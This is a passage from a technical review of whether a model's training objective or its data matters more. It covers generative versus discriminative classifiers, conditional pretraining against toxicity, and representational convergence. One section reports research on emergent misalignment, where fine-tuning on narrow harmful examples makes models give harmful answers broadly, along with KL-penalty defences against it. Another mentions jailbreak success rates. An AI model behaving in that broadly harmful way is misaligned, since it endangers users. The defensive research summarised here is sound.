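Learning about every feature does not mean giving each one the same weight. In a simplified version of the problem, a core feature equals the label, +1 or −1, plus random noise with standard deviation σ. A spurious feature is also +1 or −1, but it matches the label only 90% of the time. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier, weights each of these features by the difference between its two class averages, divided by its variance within a class. With unlimited data this gives:

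| σ | Weight of core feature | Weight of spurious feature | Accuracy when the spurious feature is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 88.9 | 4.4 | Almost 100% |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 63% |

The generative classifier relies most on whichever feature agrees with the label most consistently. This helps if the feature that matters is also the most consistent one, as with σ = 0.15. In Li and colleagues' simulations, which added over a thousand irrelevant features, the generative classifier made almost no use of the spurious feature after 16 training examples. Logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart, relied on the spurious feature until it was trained on thousands of examples. But with σ = 0.6, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and misleading examples.

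### Accuracy when the shortcut fails

The table compares the classifiers on real data. The shifted tests measure accuracy on the group where the shortcut works worst, on data from a new source, or both.

| Dataset | Ordinary test, discriminative | Ordinary test, generative | Shifted test, discriminative | Shifted test, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on misleading backgrounds) | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 |
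| CelebA (hair color) | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon (tissue slides from a new hospital) | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

The generative classifiers did better on all five shifted tests but worse on two of the ordinary ones. On CelebA, changing the data worked almost as well as changing the objective. A discriminative model trained equally often on blond and non-blond people scored 68.9% on the shifted test and 94.1% on the ordinary test, where it beat the generative model.

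The models in the image comparisons also differed in more than their loss. The generative models were diffusion networks with 395 million parameters, while the smallest discriminative networks had 26 million, although making those larger hardly helped. The diffusion models also worked on images compressed by an encoder trained on other photographs. When Li and colleagues replaced the encoder with a simple compression method fitted only to each training set, the score on the shifted Waterbirds test fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. This was still nearly twice the discriminative score, but more than a third of the original advantage had depended on the encoder. On the tissue slides, the simple method did slightly better than the encoder.

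The cleanest test used the toxic comments. Li and colleagues trained the same autoregressive transformer in three ways, with a label token either before or after the text.

| Predictions scored | Ordinary test | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Label from text | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| Text, then label from text | 91.7 | 35.4 |
| Text from label | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The second row shows that learning to predict the text is not enough to remove the shortcut. The model has to predict the text from the label. The last two rows differ only in the order of prediction, so these models would classify every comment identically if they fitted the data perfectly. In practice, moving the label to the front raised accuracy on the worst group by 26.0 points and lowered it on the ordinary test by 11.9. (Since only the label moves, one could also describe this as rewriting the data.)

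Architecture also matters. The discriminative encoder in the main comparison scored 53.3% on the worst group, so much of the 26-point gap comes from the autoregressive network's poor performance when trained to predict labels.

Generative and discriminative classifiers may not converge in performance even with more labelled data. *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues, 2017) found that generative classifiers approached their lowest error rate with fewer examples, but discriminative classifiers eventually reached a lower one. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) found that the pattern in transformers depends on model size. With 12 layers, generative models did better when data was scarce. With one layer, every model was close to guessing on small datasets, and only the discriminative encoder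 kept improving as the dataset grew.

### Using scores in pretraining

A classifier's objective affects which mistakes it makes. For a language model, it can also affect what the model writes. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens of web text. Software had scored every sentence for toxicity or for personal information, such as names and phone numbers. If R is a sentence's score, with higher values for more acceptable text, the losses treat the sentence as follows:

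- **Plain likelihood** ignores R and minimizes −log p(sentence).
- **Conditional training** puts a marker for "good" or "bad" before the sentence, depending on whether R passes a threshold, and then applies the plain loss. To generate text, the model starts from the "good" marker.
- **Unlikelihood** applies the plain loss to good sentences. For each token of a bad sentence, it minimizes −α · log(1 − p(token)), which makes the token less probable.
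- **Reward-weighted regression** multiplies the plain loss by exp(R/β), so bad sentences count for less.

α and β are constants. The researchers also tried filtering out the worst documents, but this changes the data.

They then had the models generate 4,096 texts and scored them with the same software, a classifier that estimates the probability that each text is toxic. The average score, which is therefore different from the share of toxic texts, was 0.0141 with plain likelihood and 0.0011 with conditional training, about a thirteenth as much. Conditional training did not make the models worse at predicting the last word of a passage, and its performance came closest to that of plain likelihood when the researchers fine-tuned the models on language tasks.

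The other losses were less successful with the same scores. Reward-weighted regression reduced undesirable text only slightly, probably because it still trains the model to imitate bad sentences, though with less weight. Unlikelihood greatly reduced toxicity but had little effect on personal information, and the model it trained against toxicity became very poor at predicting the last word of a text.

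Comparing these losses with each other is fairer than comparing them with plain likelihood, which does not use the scores. But part of conditional training's success comes from starting generation with the "good" marker. The model has still learned to write toxic text, and would presumably do so if started with the "bad" marker. When Korbak and colleagues searched for prompts that provoked bad outputs, the scores for every loss were still rising after ten rounds.

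The timing of the change also mattered. The researchers trained some models with plain likelihood for the first half or the first 90% of the text, then switched to a loss that used the scores. These models saw the same text in the same order as models trained conditionally throughout. Models trained conditionally from the start produced about one piece of personal information per 770 characters. The lowest rate after a switch was one per 560 characters when the switch came halfway, and one per 430 when it came at 90%. As with the causal detour in encoder training, the early objective still affected the finished model, although here the researchers also restarted the learning rate schedule at the switch.

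### What became of conditional training

Korbak and colleagues mention that Google got good results with PaLM 2, a large model, by adding such markers to only part of the pretraining data. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues inserted a tag into harmful passages and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model. When generating, the model avoids continuations that would make the tag likely. Attacks succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%, but the researchers had also filtered the data, rewritten harmful pages and added refusals, so it is unknown how much of the drop came from the tag. *Introspective X Training* (2026) replaces the two markers with five levels of quality or with a written critique of the document.

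Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain why it helps to supply the label separately. Let f be the kind of text, such as encyclopedia or forum post. A plain language model has to infer it from the context:

p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, f) · p(f | context), with the sum running over all values of f.

Anyone who writes part of the context can therefore change the model's estimate of f. If the developer provides f, the second factor disappears. The paper's 3-billion-parameter model receives 844 possible features of the upcoming text through a separate encoder that the text cannot alter. It was easier to steer than comparable open models steered with prompts or changes to their activations, and it resisted attacks that defeated those methods. This method involves much more than a change of loss, since it also required a new architecture and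 training documents spliced together from different sources.

### A penalty for drifting from the original model

Fine-tuning a chat model on a small set of harmful examples about one subject can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes how Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they fine-tuned models on insecure computer code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues later produced it in models with only half a billion parameters. Soligo and colleagues also suppressed it by penalizing the model for departing from its original predictions.

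Such a penalty needs texts on which to compare the new model with the original. If these come from outside the fine-tuning set, the model trains on additional data, and the penalty is no longer a pure change of objective. Kaczér and colleagues computed it on the fine-tuning examples themselves, so their experiment does hold the data fixed. The loss is

L = −log p(answer | question) + λ · D(p, p₀),

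where p₀ is the original model, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions, and λ is 0.1.

Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters was fine-tuned on 5,400 questions with subtly harmful answers in each of four domains. Another language model then judged Qwen2.5's answers to general questions and to new questions from the same domain. The table shows the percentage of answers that were coherent but harmful or otherwise misaligned.

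| Fine-tuning domain | General questions, no penalty | General questions, penalty | Same domain, no penalty | Same domain, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty removed more than 90% of the misbehavior on general questions in every domain. With medical advice, the remaining misbehavior was mostly limited to medical questions, which the model still answered harmfully more than a third of the time. In the legal and security domains, the penalty also removed about 60% of the behavior that the examples taught. Each score comes from a single run, but the pattern was similar in a 32-billion-parameter model.

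The type of penalty matters. When Kaczér and colleagues penalized changes in the model's internal activations instead of its predictions, misbehavior on general questions after medical training was 20.2%, about the same as with no penalty.

Penalizing changes in predictions can also prevent harmless learning. In one test, the model had to simplify arithmetic expressions in which the symbols had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38% accuracy on the three versions with swapped symbols, but accuracy with the penalty never exceeded 1%. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language in which the model had little proficiency, where accuracy rose from 41.6% to 44.6%.

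Adding data worked better than changing the loss. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in 5% of harmless examples, chosen because misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than the original model did. After medical training, misbehavior on general questions fell to 1.5%, while harmful answers to medical questions stayed at 52.4%. This came closer to a purely narrow change than the penalty did, and it supports the comparative version of data-dominance. But the researchers' results with the penalty contradict their claim that a model's behavior is "ultimately determined from the dataset", at least if it is read strictly.

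The harmful medical answers are consistent with both a model that gives bad medical advice and a model that behaves badly in general. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary, Soligo and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning produces the general version because that version requires smaller changes to the parameters and is more stable. Changing the learning rate schedule may not prevent this. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 schedules on one model and one domain, and none improved general behavior while fitting the training examples equally well. When Soligo and colleagues continued training the narrow version without the penalty, its misbehavior soon spread to other subjects.

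## Evidence that data outweighs the objective

Most of the experiments so far held the data fixed and changed the objective, so they provide little evidence for or against the comparative version of data-dominance. Testing the limit version also requires evidence from large, capable models.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks are converging to a shared statistical model of reality, even when they train with different objectives on different data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Under the hypothesis, photographs and captions are like two kinds of shadow, and a model that learned enough from either would form the same representation of the world.

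Two models should converge on which inputs they represent as similar, though their vectors may differ because models can store the same information in different coordinates. To measure this, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 inputs and found the ten nearest neighbors of each one in both models. The score, called mutual nearest-neighbor overlap, is the average share of neighbors that the two models have in common. Unrelated models would score about 0.01 (10/1,023) and identical ones would score 1. To compare a vision model with a language model, they gave the vision model photographs from Wikipedia and gave the language model the captions.

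Shekhar and colleagues compared vision models using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which takes into account the similarities between all pairs of inputs, near and far. Huh and colleagues preferred to compare each input's nearest neighbors, because it may not matter whether two models agree on the distance between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more of 19 classification tasks also had more similar internal representations. They also compared vision and language models using photographs paired with captions. Better language models were more similar to the vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, meaning that the two kinds of model shared fewer than two out of ten nearest neighbors on average. The paper leaves open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

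The 78 vision models provide less evidence about objectives than one would expect from so many models, because 60 of them were trained with contrastive losses, mostly on different collections of real or synthetic images. Only the 17 transformers covered a wide range of objectives, including classification, reconstruction and matching images to captions. The variety among the weaker models may therefore come mostly from their training images.

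The hypothesis also supports only half of Betker's claim. If models trained on different data converge too, the choice of dataset eventually matters as little as the choice of objective, provided the data is rich enough.

### Why capable models might agree

Huh and colleagues expect models' representations to converge, partly because each additional task or training example rules out some of the possible ones. They also argue that larger models are more likely to find the best solution, and that a bias toward simple solutions should lead them to the same one when several fit the data. The argument about size applies across different objectives only if those objectives have similar best solutions.

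Huh and colleagues derive the optimal representation shared by one family of contrastive objectives, which train a model to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from randomly paired ones. In this representation, the dot product of two observations' vectors equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of the ratio between how often the two occur together and how often they would by chance. SimCLR's loss rewards the same ratio. If every event in the world produces exactly one image and one caption, and no two events share either, then the ratio for two images equals the ratio for their captions. Under that assumption, a vision model and a language model that both reach the optimum must represent the same events as similar.

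The proof does not cover reconstruction or next-token prediction. It also assumes a fixed rule for which observations belong together. In SimCLR, the image alterations set this rule, so two contrastive models trained on the same photographs, one with recoloring and one without, have different best solutions. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that a caption cannot convey everything in a picture, and they found that longer, more detailed captions increased the overlap between language and vision models.

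### How much the similarity scores show

Two unrelated models can look alike under CKA if their vectors have many dimensions and the test uses few inputs, because some dimensions will correlate by chance. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more opportunities to match by chance. Since more capable models are usually wider and deeper, both effects could produce a false trend toward convergence.

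Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right images, then recomputing the score many times. If s is the original score and τ is the level that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

A score of 0.5 would thus shrink to 0.17 if shuffled pairs often reached 0.4. The researchers applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models and checked how closely each measure still tracked the ability of the language model. (Procrustes distance measures how well one set of vectors can be rotated onto another.)

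| Measure | Correlation with language ability, original | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbors, but not on the distances between them.

Even the agreement on neighbors is coarse. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbor of a car may be the only other car. With millions of pictures, a vision model may put the car next to one in the same pose, while a language model may put the car's caption next to a caption about the same make. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 picture-caption pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. The overlap stayed stable only when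 they enlarged the neighborhoods in proportion to the collection.

Pairs of vision models did much better on the same test. DINOv2, which learns from images alone, and CLIP's image encoder, which learns to match images with captions, still agreed strongly in the large collections. This is some of the better evidence that different objectives can lead to similar representations, and it is stronger than the evidence from comparing image models with text models.

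Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the trend had continued in newer language models. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent models scored higher than their predecessors but were no more similar to DINOv2. The trend partly continued on older tests of common sense and text prediction. Because these comparisons kept the vision model fixed, its limits may have capped the similarity, although the pattern was the same across four sizes of DINOv2.

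Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these replies conflict partly because they apply tests of different strictness. If the distances between three inputs are 3, 4 and 5 in one model and 3, 5 and 7 in another, the two models have the same neighbors but different geometry. Enlarging the collection while keeping the number of neighbors fixed also makes the test stricter, as well as more precise. They also found that the correction for the best-matching layer can remove a real trend. In one family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and CKA into −0.85. When the layers were chosen in advance, the trend kept its direction after calibration, so they consider global convergence an open question.

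*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also tries to defend a global pattern, by separating the relations between inputs from the distances between them. Shi and colleagues report that it found increasing agreement between models on the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs. But in their own model pairs, about 88% of the shared links only joined an input to its nearest neighbor, so this measure adds little information beyond neighbor overlap.

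Shi and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of contrastive learning with large samples, two different contrastive losses lead to the same ordering of distances but not to the same distances. This is because both losses learn the same relation between inputs but convert it into distance differently. But several of the paper's predictions failed in ordinary trained networks, so it is unclear how far the theorem extends.

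High similarity need not come from the data, either. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random, untrained parameters had more similar representations than trained ones, so much of the similarity in that study must come from the shared transformer architecture. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) raises a separate objection. It accepts that models agree across kinds of data but questions what they are supposed to converge to, since the probability distribution of events in the world is not itself a representation.

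### Whether similarity carries over to other images

Two models might treat photographs of animals alike and satellite images quite differently. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) tested how much the similarity between models depends on the images. They used CKA to measure the similarity of every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 image collections, which gave 2,016 scores per collection. They then correlated these scores between every pair of collections, 253 pairs in all.

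A high correlation means that if models A and B are more alike than A and C on one collection, the same usually holds on the other. The average correlation over all models was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. The researchers then repeated the analysis within and between groups of models.

| Objective | Models | Training data | Consistency within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised, images only | 20 | ImageNet-1k (16 models) or a larger image collection (4) | Highest |
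| Matching images to text | 14 | Web collections with hundreds of millions of pairs or more | Middle |
| Classification of labelled images | 30 | ImageNet-1k (21 models) or ImageNet-21k (9) | Lowest |

Consistency was lowest between the classification models and the image-text models. The objective mattered more than model size, and architecture made little difference. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that training on classification or captions ties a model to particular categories, so its representations depend more on whether the test images contain those categories.

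Their title refers to how consistent the similarity between models is across collections, not to how similar the models are. Very dissimilar models could be perfectly consistent if their differences were the same on every collection. The image-text models were the most similar to one another, while the self-supervised models were the most consistent. The consistency ranking also depends on the measure. With a version of CKA that emphasizes nearby inputs, the classification models were more consistent than the image-text models.

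A larger problem is that the objective and the data varied together, as the table shows. None of the image-text models were trained on ImageNet, and only classification models were trained on ImageNet-21k. To check their result, the researchers picked six models, one for each combination of the three objectives and two architectures (a smaller convolutional network and a larger transformer). The self-supervised models were again the most consistent. But the six models did not share their training data, so the check rules out architecture and size as explanations but does not rule out data.

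Ciernik and colleagues isolated the effect of data in a smaller test. They compared two versions of each of four convolutional networks, one trained to classify objects in ImageNet and the other to classify scenes. The two versions differed only in their training images and labels. The scene models were more consistent with one another than the object models were. Data can therefore change consistency even when the kind of objective stays the same, though four architectures are too few to tell whether data or the objective has the larger effect.

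The study also gives a reason to doubt that all strong models are alike. On datasets with a narrow subject, such as flowers or pets, models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations. On ImageNet the connection was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations, apparently because a varied set of photographs can be classified accurately in more than one way.

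*Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* varied the overlap between models' datasets and between their tasks, in models ranging from small classifiers to large language models. In many settings, more overlap of either kind was associated with greater representational similarity. According to the summary in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), the association was especially strong when both datasets and tasks overlapped.

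### Changing the training images

The strongest evidence that data outweighs the objective comes from vision research, where several groups have found that the choice of images mattered more than the choice of objective.

*A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation in brains and machines* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) used 224 models to predict the brain activity of people looking at photographs. When other factors were equal, convolutional networks and transformers did about equally well, and so did models trained on images alone and models trained to match images with text. Differences in training images had the largest and most consistent effect. Ciernik and colleagues summarize the study as showing that training data may influence similarity more than architecture, objective or the choice of measure.

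However, predicting brain activity is a lenient test and may miss the differences that objectives produce. The researchers fit a new regression from each model's features to the brain data, and this regression can give useful features more weight and ignore the rest. Conwell and colleagues note that many models predicted brain activity equally well despite clear differences in their representations.

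*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examines why CLIP loses far less accuracy than ordinary ImageNet classifiers on unusual versions of the same categories, such as sketches, where those classifiers lose much of theirs. CLIP differs from them in its contrastive loss and its use of language, but also in the number and variety of its training images. To separate these factors, the researchers recovered the original text that people had posted with many ImageNet photographs and trained CLIP-style models on those pairs. These models were no more robust than ordinary classifiers. Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness mainly to its more diverse training images, and conclude that the loss and language contribute little or nothing.

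This result clearly supports the claim that data matters more than the objective. Many people had credited the new objective with an improvement that came from the data, and training with that objective on the old images did not reproduce it. But the result covers only robustness to one kind of distribution shift. When Li and colleagues compared generative and discriminative classifiers trained on the same labelled images, the objective had a large effect on accuracy in cases where a misleading cue no longer predicted the label.

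Models trained on images alone had usually done worse than CLIP at supplying visual information to a language model that answers questions about pictures, but they had also trained on different, often smaller collections of images. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), Fan, Tong and colleagues trained image-only models with up to 7 billion parameters on the web images that researchers use for CLIP-style models. With enough scale, these models matched CLIP-style models on a broad range of visual questions and kept improving as they grew.

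Both models learned from the same two billion images, but the CLIP-style model also learned from their captions. The experiment therefore varied the data as well as the objective. The result shows that, at least for these tasks, a model can do without the captions and the objective that uses them. The captions still influenced the image-only model indirectly, because the people who assembled the collection had used them to select the images.

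Changing the objective can also leave most of a network almost unchanged. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained convolutional networks on ImageNet with several classification losses and forms of regularization, then compared them layer by layer with CKA. The networks differed noticeably only in their last few layers.

Those few layers still affected how well the networks transferred to other tasks. Many of the alternative losses improved accuracy on ImageNet by pulling images of the same category closer together, which removed details that other tasks need. When the networks were frozen and only a new classifier was trained for another task, features from these losses did substantially worse than those from ordinary cross-entropy. When the whole network was fine-tuned, the choice of loss hardly mattered.

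### How both kinds of evidence can be right

A similarity score summarizes a whole set of inputs and features, so it can be nearly perfect even when one model lacks a particular ability. Suppose one model represents 100 uncorrelated features of a photograph with equal variance, and another represents 99 of them but not which way the object faces. With many test images, their linear CKA is √(99/100), or about 0.995, even though the second model cannot distinguish a photograph from its mirror image.

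The same goes for language models. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, the two versions of GLM were about equally good at forward questions, so a test without reversed questions would have found little difference between them. *Convergence Without Understanding* found that language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters agreed in how they represented their inputs but not in how they reasoned about them. Agreement was strongest on hard problems, where reasoning failed. Objectives can also affect one kind of similarity more than another. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) compared training a model to copy another model's vectors with training it to copy only the relations between them. The two objectives changed two measures of similarity by different amounts.

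Comparisons between data and objectives also depend on how much researchers vary each one. Suppose changing the objective raises a score by 5 points, replacing synthetic images with photographs raises it by 20, and replacing one web collection with another raises it by 2. The effect of data is then four times that of the objective when photographs replace synthetic images, but less than half when one web collection replaces another, so neither ratio holds in general.

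Kornblith and colleagues compared only losses that use the same labels for the same purpose, and found differences near the end of the network. Shekhar and colleagues compared reconstruction with joint embedding and found differences from the early layers on. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) selected 35 vision models, all trained on ImageNet, to isolate architecture and objective. Because the data never changes, any difference between these models will look like an effect of architecture or objective.

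Averages over several benchmarks can hide effects that point in opposite directions. In the Ettin pair with 400 million parameters, the encoder led by 3.1 points on inference and 2.3 on retrieval, while the decoder led by 4.9 on generation. Averaged over the three, the models are only 0.2 points apart, which makes it look as if the objective made almost no difference, although it determined which model was better at each task.
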